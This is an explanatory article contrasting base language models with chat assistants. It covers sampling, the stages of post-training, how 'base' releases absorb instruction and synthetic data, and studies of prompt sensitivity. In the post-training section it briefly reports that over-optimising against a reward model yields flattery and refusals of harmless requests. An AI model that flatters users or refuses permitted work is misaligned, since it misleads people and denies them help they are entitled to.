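# Base models and chat assistants: which expectations about language model behaviour carry over

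## What is a base model, and how does chat training change it?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two phases. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous collection of web pages, books, code and papers, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts well how each text continues. The result is a base model. During post-training, developers train the base model further to answer a user's messages in a set role, which makes it a chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Most people who have used a language model have never used a base model.

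### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, chunks of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training document. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Lambert says pretraining usually uses between 5 and more than 50 trillion tokens.

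To turn the model's forecasts into text, the software around the model draws one token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of a document, or until the text fills the context window, the maximum length the model can take in.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At temperature T, the software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a text begins "I'm feeling overwhelmed with" and the vocabulary holds only four tokens. The numbers in this example are invented.

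| Next token | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 (unchanged) | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| work | 99% | 68% | 50% | 38% |
| everything | 1% | 25% | 30% | 29% |
| emotion | under 1% | 6% | 15% | 21% |
| joy | under 1% | 1% | 5% | 12% |

At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.50 becomes 0.25, 0.30 becomes 0.09, and the other two shrink to 0.0225 and 0.0025. These add up to 0.365, so the probability of "work" is 0.25 divided by 0.365, or 68%. At a temperature of 0.1 the software would write "work" almost every time. At 2, "joy" comes up about once in eight draws. The model's own forecast is the same in all four columns. Two models at the same temperature can still differ a great deal in how varied their output is, because their forecasts differ.

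### What each stage of post-training rewards

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect pairs of a message and a good answer to it, and train the model to predict the answer. Lambert (2025) points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT uses the same loss function (the penalty that training tries to reduce) as pretraining. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, which is 0.69 for a token predicted at 50% and 0.11 for one predicted at 90%. SFT uses different data from pretraining, and developers mask the user's message so that only the tokens in the reply count toward the loss. SFT therefore trains the model to imitate one particular good answer to each message, token by token.

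Models normally learn to use a chat template at this stage too. A chat template is a set of markers that separate system text (standing instructions from the developer), user text and assistant text. When someone sends a message in a chat product, the software adds a marker before it to open the user's turn, another after it to close the turn, and a last one to open the assistant's turn. That last marker signals that a reply comes next, although some models don't need it, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, lists proper use of the template among the things SFT teaches, along with following instructions and formatting answers. Even with the markers, the input is still a single string of tokens that the assistant continues one token at a time, but post-training has changed which continuations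 are likely.

Imitation has a limit, though. A demonstration gives the model one good answer and no information about which of two decent answers is better. Preference optimisation supplies that. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers to the same message, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts the raters' choices:

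P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the formula predicts that raters choose A 73% of the time. The language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where this stage began, and β sets how much that movement costs. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. Without a brake, training can find answers that score well and aren't good; in his lecture, Lambert lists wordiness, flattery and refusals of harmless requests among the known results.

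Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but is simpler. It uses a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, and raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the starting model, by more than that of the rejected one. It needs no separate reward model, and the language model generates no new answers during training. With either method, preference optimisation rewards whole answers of the kind that human or automated raters prefer. This contributes a lot to much of what people recognise as the chatbot style, such as the warmth and the bulleted lists.

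The newest common stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the result, such as whether the final number matches the known solution or the code passes its tests, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's taste. According to Lambert, this method makes hundreds or thousands of passes over a small set of problems, whereas SFT normally makes one or two passes over its data. The reward is mainly for correctness, though some developers add small bonuses for keeping to a format or staying in one language.

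The conventional order is SFT, preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning, but developers sometimes depart from it. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what changes inside models during post-training, follows several models, including OLMo 2 7B, which went through the conventional order, and Apertus 1.5 8B, which went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo models, also released versions of Olmo 3 that skip SFT and DPO and apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Models built from the same base can also share some of their post-training. Olmo 3 has a "Think" version that writes out its reasoning and an "Instruct" version for conversation. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the Instruct line starts from the Think line's SFT checkpoint (a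 saved copy of the model), so it has already trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples before it starts on its own 2.2 million.

Post-training used to take very little computation compared with pretraining. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, *Large Language Models* (2026) gives 4.9 units of computation for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pretraining the underlying GPT-3, a share of under 2%. The share has since grown, and by Lambert's figures it was about 5% for DeepSeek R1 in early 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly 47 days of pretraining and 9 of post-training for the 32-billion-parameter Think version of the model. Those figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because they measure calendar days rather than computation and the post-training days include repeated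 runs to find good settings. Still, there is less reason now than in 2022 to think of chat training as a thin layer on top of pretraining.

### One message, two models

The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), a teaching page for non-specialists, opens with an everyday message: "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?" The message was given to both the base and chat versions of Ministral 3 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral AI.

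The chat version will probably offer sympathy and some advice, such as writing down the tasks, dropping or postponing a few, and talking to a manager, because its training pairs included many requests for help with answers addressed to the person asking.

A base model treats the message as the opening of some document. Its two sentences might begin a forum post, in which case the next sentence could be something like "I have three deadlines this week and my boss keeps adding more." They might also open a list of sample questions for a counselling course, and then the next line would be another question. Replies from strangers could follow too, some kind and some not. All of these are good predictions, and a direct, considerate answer is only one more possibility.

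Real outputs show the same pattern. Asked to list three causes of the First World War, the Ministral base model produced what looks like a page from a homework-help site, with two user names, time stamps and a heading for one answer, but the printed output names no cause of the war. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, includes a sample prompt asking for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with more requests of the same type, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, while InstructGPT began its answer with "People went to the moon".

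A base model can supply the same fact as a chat assistant. Lambert gave the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base and to Tülu 3 405B, a chat assistant made from that base model. Both named George W. Bush. Tülu added his dates in office and stopped after two sentences. The base model went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and the position of 2009 in the calendar. Post-training had changed the form of the reply and where it ended.

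Each model does what its training rewarded. Pretraining rewarded the base model for giving high probability to whatever came next in real documents, where a question is often followed by another question. Post-training rewarded the assistant for replies. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different than safely and effectively doing a task". Calling the base model's output a failure means judging it by an aim it was not trained for.

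These examples slightly exaggerate the contrast. The New Mexico page is a classroom demonstration with four prompts and three runs of each. The chat version received its template and the base model received bare text, so their inputs differed as well as their training. Both ran at a temperature of 0.1, which encourages the repetitive loops that the page presents as typical of base models. At that temperature, sampling almost always selects the most likely next token, so a pattern continues as long as the most likely token repeats it. A base model can answer well when the prompt looks like a document in which an answer comes next. Many recent base models have also been trained on assistant-style data before post-training, so GPT-3's list of requests shows a starker difference than a 2026 model might.

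### Where expectations about models come from

An intuition here means an expectation, formed by using models, that decides which experiments a researcher runs and how they read the results. A researcher who has used only chat assistants expects a model to attempt the task it is given. When GPT-3 produces four more requests in the moon-landing sample, they would naturally conclude that it can't explain the moon landing, and try a larger model next. A researcher used to base models would attribute the same output to the prompt, and would rewrite the prompt. OpenAI leaned towards the second reading, describing its training as a way of unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were difficult to draw out through prompting alone.

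The typical researcher was once used to base models. Before InstructGPT, people who used GPT-3 through OpenAI's API (its paid programming interface) had to write prompts carefully to get what they wanted, and they learned to think about what sort of document they were starting. In January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default. It had a strong commercial reason to do so, since its raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, released at the end of that year, was trained with nearly the same method, and almost everyone who started using language models after that has thought of them as something that answers the user.

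Working directly with a base model now takes some effort. Developers don't always publish the base model, even when they publish the assistant. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open model from Alibaba, has no released base version. Even when a base model is available, a chat interface is a poor way to study it. The University of New Mexico team had to call the model from code because chat interfaces suppressed the behaviour they wanted to show. A newcomer can easily do years of research without seeing a raw continuation, while researchers who learned on GPT-3 may have habits that no longer fit the assistants they now study.

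Five expectations from chat products matter most for research. Chat users expect a model to refuse harmful requests, to keep one persona (a character with its own traits, knowledge and aims), and to express more confidence when it is more likely to be right. They also expect much the same answer when they ask twice, and they expect the task in a prompt to affect the answer more than the framing, meaning everything that suggests what kind of text the prompt is and who is writing it. Researchers can test each expectation on a matched pair, a base model and the chat assistant made from it, by giving both the same task.

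## Has a model released as "base" really seen no assistant training?

A matched pair of base and chat models shows the effect of post-training most clearly when the base model has never trained on an assistant's answers. Few recent base models meet that condition. Arcee AI, an American developer, writes in *Trinity Large*, a post about its 400-billion-parameter model, that "most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in." Arcee was advertising its own model as an exception, but other developers' reports support the claim.

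Assistant behaviour can enter pretraining in three ways. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have posted chatbot answers on the web, and developers collect those pages with other web text. Developers also add instructions with example answers, or text that a chat assistant wrote for training. And they remove text they consider unsafe, which changes which kinds of replies to harmful requests the model sees. In each case the model learns by predicting the next token, so a developer can truthfully call the result "pretrained only".

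### Chatbot answers on the web

The Chinese company DeepSeek says it added no synthetic data (text that a model wrote for training) when it trained V3-Base, the base model under its R1 reasoning model. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as using only plain web pages and e-books, some of which contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that, during peer review of the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that its base model, like most others, had taken in whatever AI-generated text was already online.

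This affects what researchers can learn from R1 about reinforcement learning. The method works best when the base model already produces good candidate answers. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains that if the right answer is among the base model's 15 most likely answers, training can move it to the top. V3-Base may have produced good candidates partly because its training data included other models' answers, but how much this helped is unknown.

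Quality filters could further increase the share of chatbot-like text. Developers usually score web pages with a small classifier and keep the best. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3's classifier using random web pages as examples of bad text. Their examples of good text included UltraChat, a set of conversations generated with ChatGPT, and WildChat, a set of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. They then repeated high-scoring pages up to seven times in the training data and dropped low-scoring ones. A page that reads like a ChatGPT answer should score well. But the good examples also included Reddit users' explanations for beginners, so the classifier may score clear explanations highly regardless of who wrote them.

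### Instructions and model-written text that developers add

Alibaba's Qwen models are the best-documented case. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) says that pretraining included "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to improve instruction following, and that earlier Qwen models filtered the pretraining data and generated some of it. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists the models that generated pretraining data, including Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a chat assistant. Reward models, a tool from preference optimisation, then filtered the generated text. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes trillions of synthetic pretraining tokens, in formats that include question-answering and instructions.

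Developers often add such material in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses a smaller and more selective mix of text. They usually lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) at the same time, which is called annealing. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) credits a specialised mix at this point with large gains on benchmarks. For its successor, Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues list every source in the midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens. Grouped by kind, it looks like this:

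| Kind of text in Olmo 3's midtraining | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific PDFs | 32.4% |
| Code | 20.0% |
| Synthetic maths problems and discussions | 19.2% |
| Synthetic question-and-answer text | 13.9% |
| Synthetic reasoning, written out step by step | 8.3% |
| Instructions with answers | 6.1% |

The last row is about 6.1 billion tokens, nearly four times the 1.6 billion that *OLMoTrace* (2025) reports for the entire post-training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct. Olmo 3 trained on all of this instruction data before its post-training began. Most of it is Flan, a 2021 collection of benchmark tasks reworded as instructions, which doesn't read much like a conversation. The other 1.1 billion tokens come from the SFT examples for the chat assistant Tülu 3, which do read like conversations.

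Six per cent may also understate the influence of this text. Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, although they were concerned with leaked test questions rather than assistant behaviour. The last stage of Olmo 3's pretraining, which lengthened its context window, took about two-thirds of its text from the same mix.

The developers tested midtraining with and without the instruction and reasoning data, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including the data raised the average score on their base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7 and the maths score from 43.1 to 48.7. They also put candidate models through a quick round of SFT to see which data mix best prepared them for post-training. Olmo 3 Base is a borderline case if a base model is one that has not been through any stage meant to turn it into an assistant.

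Some midtraining now covers tool use as well as conversation. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes midtraining on synthetic user requests and long records of agents, models that carry out a task in many steps by running commands and reading the results. The developers generated these records with programs such as Claude Code and OpenHands and threw out the failed attempts. Adding more records from one program kept improving performance in that program but helped little in others. So Qwen3-Coder-Next was learning the conventions of particular products before post-training.

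Arcee's Trinity-Large-TrueBase is an exception because it was saved before annealing and before training on any instruction data. VentureBeat says developers typically introduce such data in the second and third phases of pretraining. Arcee released three checkpoints from the same training run: TrueBase after 10 trillion tokens, Base after the full 17 trillion, and Preview after light post-training.

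TrueBase was probably still trained on a great deal of model-written text. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Arcee's data supplier generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, mostly by rewriting web pages. Some of the rewriting turned pages into question-and-answer pairs or gave them a more teacherly tone. The developers used the same mixture in every phase, with extra maths and code later, so the first 10 trillion tokens almost certainly included some of this synthetic text. A model trained without what Arcee counts as instruction data can therefore still learn that a clear answer follows a question.

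Distillation is harder to assess. In distillation, a small model trains to match a larger model's next-token probabilities, as well as or instead of the token that actually came next. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that Google used distillation in pretraining Gemma 3, with an undisclosed larger model as the teacher. If the teacher was a chat assistant, Gemma 3 could have picked up some of its habits even when the training text was ordinary web pages. This is much less of a concern if the teacher was a base model.

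### Removing unsafe text

Google has filtered pretraining data for safety across several generations of Gemma. The report on *Gemma 2* (2024) says the aim was to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances". The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says the filtering should make both the pretrained and the fine-tuned checkpoints less likely to produce harmful content. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) is vaguer. It mentions "careful input data pre-processing" and the removal of personal and other sensitive data, and it applies its safety policies to the fine-tuned models. Gemma 4's base model may therefore not have gone through the same filter as Gemma 3's.

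"Filtered for safety" can also mean different things. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight strategies developers use to try to reduce harm through their pretraining data.

Filtering training data can make refusals more likely without adding any. Suppose 100 pages contain a harmful request, followed by help on 50 pages, a refusal on 10 and a change of subject on 40. If a filter removes 40 of the pages with help, the share with refusals rises from 10% to 17%. A real filter could have the opposite effect if it is crude enough to delete refusals along with the harmful requests they answer. Filtering also can't explain stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", which the model must have learned from text that contains them.

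### Base models from before ChatGPT

The simplest way to rule out ChatGPT's influence is to use a model whose training text is older than ChatGPT. Pythia, a family of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI, was trained on a text collection published in 2020. Meta's LLaMA 1 came out in early 2023 but also used text from before ChatGPT. Both still refuse some harmful requests, so a refusal from a base model doesn't prove that ChatGPT influenced it. Text from before ChatGPT can still include instruction data, because instruction datasets such as Flan are also older than ChatGPT.

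Pythia and LLaMA 1 are also much weaker than current models. If LLaMA 1 behaves differently from Qwen3, the reason could be the chatbot text in Qwen3's training data, or that LLaMA 1 understands the prompt less well. Testing these explanations separately would require a recent model trained only on older text, and none of the prominent recent base models was trained that way. Olmo 3's web data runs to June 2025, DeepSeek found answers from OpenAI models in its web data, and Trinity's training data includes trillions of synthetic tokens.

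### Signs a user can check

Users often can't see a base model's training data, so a common test is to put a message in the chat template and see whether the model replies properly. But a model can learn the template and learn to be an assistant separately. Ettinger and colleagues midtrained a model on Tülu 3's examples with the special chat markers left in. The model kept producing the markers in its output, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer extract the answers. When the same template was written in ordinary text, the score was 46. For Olmo 3 Base, the developers removed the markers and separated the messages with blank lines. The model was therefore trained on many assistant answers but could still fail a template test.

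Qwen3.5-9B-Base could mislead in the other direction, by seeming to have had more assistant training than it did. Qwen describes it as "pre-trained only", but says it trained the chat markers so that users can fine-tune the model efficiently with the official template. If the model handles the template well, training on the markers may be the only reason. The model's page also gives its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training", which may be a line copied from the chat version. One user asked Qwen on the discussion page whether the checkpoint had received any instruction tuning, safety training or midtraining on assistant answers, because any of these would confound research on post-training.

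A base model may also call itself ChatGPT when asked who it is. This is good evidence that its training text mentions ChatGPT, and so that some of the text dates from late 2022 or after. It isn't evidence that the developer trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, since DeepSeek's web pages could produce the same reply by accident. "ChatGPT" is also a good prediction in any recent document where someone asks an assistant for its name. A model that gives no such name may still have seen many assistant answers, because developers can delete the sentences that name the assistant and keep the rest.

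Answering a bare question is even weaker evidence, because a base model can do that without any assistant training. The evidence is stronger if the model gives one direct answer to an unusual request, addresses the user and then stops, since few ordinary documents do that. Even then, question-and-answer pairs like Trinity's could be the cause. For any of these tests, drawing many samples at a temperature of 1 and counting how often the behaviour appears is better than looking at one reply at a low temperature.

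Researchers can check this better when developers publish training data or intermediate checkpoints. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds word-for-word matches between a model's reply and its full training data, so a user can see whether a typical assistant phrase also appears in the pretraining text. A match shows that the model could have learned the phrase there, though it may have learned it elsewhere. A researcher can also compare checkpoints from one run. If Trinity-Large-Base does something that TrueBase doesn't, the cause lies in the training on the last 7 trillion tokens. That stage of training included instruction data, but also annealing and more maths and code, so the comparison alone can't show which of these was responsible.

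### What the label leaves open

"Base" refers to a point in a developer's training pipeline, and developers differ in what they include before that point. When researchers compare a base model with its chat assistant, they measure only the effect of training between those two checkpoints. Suppose a behaviour appears in 5% of outputs before midtraining, 40% after it and 90% after post-training. If the base model is released after midtraining, researchers comparing the two released models would see the 50 points that post-training added but miss the 35 that midtraining added. If the behaviour already appeared in 90% of the base model's outputs, they might conclude that it came from ordinary human writing, when an earlier assistant had written the relevant text.

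So a finding about Qwen3's base model might not hold for Pythia, or even for Gemma 3. Such a finding is more convincing if it appears in several model families with different pretraining data, including at least one from before ChatGPT. A study of a single base and chat pair should at least name the exact checkpoint and report what the developer has disclosed about instruction data, synthetic text and filtering.

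## How much does the wording of a prompt change what each kind of model does?

Users of a base model have only the prompt to bring out the part they want of what it learned in pretraining. Chat users rarely have to think about this, because post-training has already made a reply the likely continuation. Some kinds of rewording affect base models a great deal and assistants very little, but for other kinds the assistant is often the more sensitive of the two.

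### The prompt as evidence about a document

To predict well, a base model must use the text so far to narrow down which kind of document it is continuing. A mixture formula gives an idealised version of this:

P(next | prompt) = sum over documents of P(document | prompt) × P(next | document, prompt)

P(document | prompt) is the probability that the prompt comes from a given kind of document. P(next | document, prompt) is the probability of a particular continuation if the prompt comes from that kind of document. Suppose the prompt is "Why does the moon have phases?" and only three kinds of document could contain it. The numbers are invented.

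| Kind of document | Probability, given the bare question | Chance that an answer comes next | Product | Probability after one worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam paper | 50% | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Forum thread | 30% | 30% | 9% | 31% |
| FAQ page | 20% | 95% | 19% | 66% |

The products add up to 29%, so the model would answer immediately in about three samples out of ten. In most of the others, it would write another exam question or continue writing as the person who started the thread.

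If a different question, "Why is the sky blue?", and its answer appear above this one, the exam paper becomes much less likely, because exam papers rarely print answers. Under Bayes' rule, each new probability is the old one multiplied by the chance that such a document prints an answer after a question, divided by the total of 29%. The last column shows the results. The chance that an answer follows the question about the moon rises from 29% to 72%. A second worked example would raise it to 86% and a third to 92%, so most of the increase comes from the first. This is why few-shot prompts, which show worked examples before the case to be completed, suit base models so well.

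An instruction can also make an answer less likely. Exam papers, for example, often contain the line "Answer the following question in one sentence". If the line is five times as common in exam papers as in the other two kinds of document, the probability that the document is an exam paper rises to 83% and the chance of an answer falls to 11%. An instruction helps with a base model only if the text it asks for usually follows it in the documents that contain it. Many recent base models were trained on data that includes instructions with answers, so instructions should fail less often with them than with GPT-3.

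Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave this account a formal basis. They proved that a model can pick up a task from examples by inferring a hidden "concept" the examples share, even though a string of examples doesn't look like an ordinary document. The proof covers text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple generators that move between hidden states and produce a word from each. Real web text is much messier. Small models trained on such synthetic text did learn from examples, but the order of the examples affected the results, and in some cases the models did better with no examples.

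The formula explains little about what happens inside a large model. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) lists as open problems how a model acquires such concepts in pretraining and how examples lead it to the right one. The survey also counts any useful hidden information as a concept, which makes the account easy to fit to almost any result afterwards. The formula is more useful as a guide to writing prompts.

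Examples can also override a misleading instruction, provided that they agree with one another. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) describes a test that gave a model between 1 and 50 worked arithmetic examples, with the operator sign as the instruction, and measured how much the output would shift if the instruction changed slightly. When the sign was correct, this sensitivity was low regardless of the number of examples. When the prompt biased the model towards multiplication, sensitivity started high and fell as examples were added. When each example carried a wrong sign chosen at random, sensitivity rose with every added example. The study calls the model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, pretrained, but its name lacks the "-Base" ending that Alibaba gives its base models, so it may have been an assistant.

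### One hundred openings for a random number

The formula predicts that a change of tone can change a base model's answer even when the task stays the same, because tone is evidence about who is writing. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) tested this with 15 random choices, such as rolling a die or picking a prime number under 50. The researchers kept the request for each task the same but varied the start of the reply, which they wrote and the model then completed. They used 100 openings in very different styles, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "tyty ur # is" and "Aye aye captain! Thar number be:".

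For each task and opening, they sampled replies at temperature 1 until 2,000 of them contained a valid answer that a program could extract. They did this at four checkpoints each of OLMo 2 7B and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3: the base model, and the model after SFT, after DPO, and after the final stage of reinforcement learning. Each checkpoint therefore produced up to 100 distributions per task, one for each opening.

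The base models' distributions differed widely from one opening to another. When the task was to pick a digit, one opening led mostly to 7 while another favoured 1. After SFT, all the openings gave nearly the same distribution, which closely resembled the one the base model had produced for one of the 100 openings. Samanta and colleagues call that earlier distribution the seed, after the seed crystal around which a liquid solidifies.

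They define the distance between two distributions as the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference in probability across the possible answers. The seed is the base distribution with the smallest average distance to the SFT distributions. They then calculate

distance ratio = (largest distance from the seed to any SFT distribution) / (largest distance from the seed to any base distribution)

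A low ratio means that even the most unusual opening after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives a result close to the seed, while at least one of the base model's openings gives a result far from it. The ratio fell sharply at SFT in both model families.

Another measure is the total probability that a distribution puts on the seed's main answers, meaning the most likely answers that together make up 90% of the seed's probability. If the seed gives 40% to 7, 25% to 3, 15% to 4 and 10% to 8, those four digits are its main answers. With the base models' average set to 1.00, this measure rose through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning to about 1.43 for OLMo 2 and 1.28 for Tülu 3. The later stages moved the distributions slightly away from the seed's exact shape, mostly by making its peaks higher.

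The prompt "Thar number be:" is good evidence that a pirate is speaking, and pirates in stories may have favourite numbers, so the wording can affect which number a base model picks. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the assistant picks the number in its usual way and only the words around it sound like a pirate's.

The evidence that the openings converge is strong, because the numerator of the distance ratio uses the worst case. It's less clear that SFT selected a distribution from the base model. The researchers chose the seed after seeing the SFT results, by taking the best match among 100 varied candidates, so a fairly close match could have turned up by chance. They also searched one family's base model for the distribution closest to the other family's SFT results. This seed predicted the other family's later stages as well, so they suggest that the seed depends more on the task and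 the data than on the model. But the Allen Institute for AI made both assistants, and OLMo 2's post-training followed the recipe for Tülu 3, so the two cases are not as independent as the researchers present them.

Choosing an integer from 1 to 500 was the exception. The distance ratio fell at SFT and stayed low, as in the other tasks, but the probability on the seed's main answers went down instead of up. Samanta and colleagues attribute this to the measures, which are less reliable with so many options. With 2,000 samples, each integer comes up only four times on average, so many numbers count as main answers only by chance. For open-ended choices, such as naming a random colour, they couldn't find a seed among the 100 openings. They used the average SFT distribution instead, and probability still concentrated on that distribution's main answers in the later stages.

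The experiment probably understates how much openings matter to a base model. The researchers discarded replies without a valid number and skipped openings that produced one less than 1% of the time, so they measured which number a model gives, not whether it gives one. They also varied only the assistant's first words, so the experiment doesn't show how much an assistant depends on the wording of the user's request.

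### Rewording the question

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, varied the question itself and found the assistant more sensitive. They gave Llama 2 7B, in its base and chat versions, 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions. One version of a question might ask who succeeded Arthur Balfour as British prime minister, and another who took over the office from him. They drew 12 answers per question, divided equally among several paraphrases, and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They could then split the variance of the answers into a part between paraphrases and a part within each paraphrase:

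prompt sensitivity ratio = variance between paraphrases / total variance

A model that ignored wording completely would still score above zero, because averages of a few random samples differ by chance. With two paraphrases and six answers to each, its expected ratio is 16.7%. The base model scored 34.0% on TriviaQA and 25.5% on Natural Questions, while the chat version scored 38.0% and 32.1%. The chat version scored higher in all eight comparisons, but the gap shrank to about one point with six paraphrases and two answers to each.

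This ratio measures the share of variance that lies between paraphrases, so it can rise even when rewording moves the answers no more than before. Suppose the variance is 2 between paraphrases and 4 within them, a ratio of 33%. If post-training halves the variance within paraphrases and leaves the variance between them unchanged, the ratio rises to 50%. Post-training often makes repeated answers to one prompt more alike, which could explain the entire result.

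Another result in the study fits either reading. Cox and colleagues tested how well variation among a model's answers identified the questions it got wrong, scored as the chance that a wrong answer comes with more variation than a right one. For the chat version on TriviaQA, the score rose from 79.2% with a single wording to 83.6% with six. For the base model, it rose only from 87.5% to 88.1%. Sampling the assistant repeatedly with one wording therefore misses some disagreement that other wordings reveal. Agreement across ten answers from a chat assistant is a better sign of reliability when the question is also reworded.

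### Are tone, layout and paraphrase different things?

Samanta and colleagues found that post-training nearly removes the effect of wording, while Cox and colleagues found that it slightly increases it. One explanation is that sensitivity to register is separate from sensitivity to paraphrase. Post-training would make the model answer as the same character whatever the register of the prompt, but its answers would still depend on the exact phrasing of the question. The results may also differ because the experiments used different models, measures and tasks. One asked for a random digit, which has no correct value, and the other asked trivia questions, which have correct answers.

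Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, come closer to a fair test, because they applied several kinds of rewording to the same matched pairs with one measure. They made 20 paraphrases of each prompt and 20 versions with a different layout, along with 20 that contained spelling errors. Their index starts from the reply a model gives to one version of a prompt and asks how much less or more likely the same reply becomes under another version:

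|log P(reply | version A) − log P(reply | version B)| / number of tokens in the reply

They average this over all pairs of versions. An index of 0.25 means that switching versions typically changes the probability per token by a factor of about 1.3, and 0.66 means a factor of about 1.9. These are the results on 5,000 open-ended requests from Alpaca, a set of instructions:

| Model | Layout: base | Layout: chat | Paraphrase: base | Paraphrase: chat |
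|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

In every pair, the chat version was more sensitive to paraphrase than the base model but equally or less sensitive to layout. So "sensitivity to wording" covers at least two properties, and post-training can move them in opposite directions. Part of the paraphrase result may come from how the index works. A model that puts most of its probability on one reply gives very little to any other, so it can score high even when two paraphrases lead to the same advice in slightly different words. Replies were also cut off after 30 tokens, and the first sentence of an assistant's reply often repeats the user's phrasing. But these effects alone wouldn't explain why the chat versions scored the same or lower on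 layout.

The pattern was less consistent on multiple-choice questions. Layout mattered far more than paraphrase, and the chat versions were less sensitive to layout than the base models in every pair but Mistral's, or three of the four.

Chatterjee and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama 2 base model on the Flan instructions, without preference optimisation. Its sensitivity to paraphrase on Alpaca was 0.27, close to the base model's 0.25 and far below the chat version's 0.66. Learning to follow instructions therefore doesn't seem to cause the increase by itself. The cause could be preference optimisation or the conversational examples in the chat version's own supervised fine-tuning. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) suggests that the loss function may also matter. Models trained with the usual loss, which counts only the reply, were often more prompt-sensitive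 than their base models, and Llama 3 8B was more sensitive on every dataset. Giving the reply tokens less weight consistently reduced the sensitivity.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence on the other side in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They studied 50 open models and found almost every chat version less sensitive to prompt changes than its base model. Most of their tests changed only letter case and separators in multiple-choice questions, so it is unsurprising that they agree with Chatterjee and colleagues on layout. But they found the same for paraphrases and reordered instructions on Dolly-15k, a set of mostly open-ended requests, which contradicts the table above.

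Qin and colleagues break a model's score for the correct token into contributions from combinations of words, such as "green" and "hand" in "He is a green hand", and calculate how much each contribution changes when the prompt changes. Most of the large contributions shifted even when the final answer stayed the same. The method also rescales the contributions for each input, which removes differences in how strongly a model favours its answer. This rescaling could explain why their results disagree with the older studies, if those studies partly measured how concentrated the assistants' outputs are. The newer models in their sample could also explain the disagreement.

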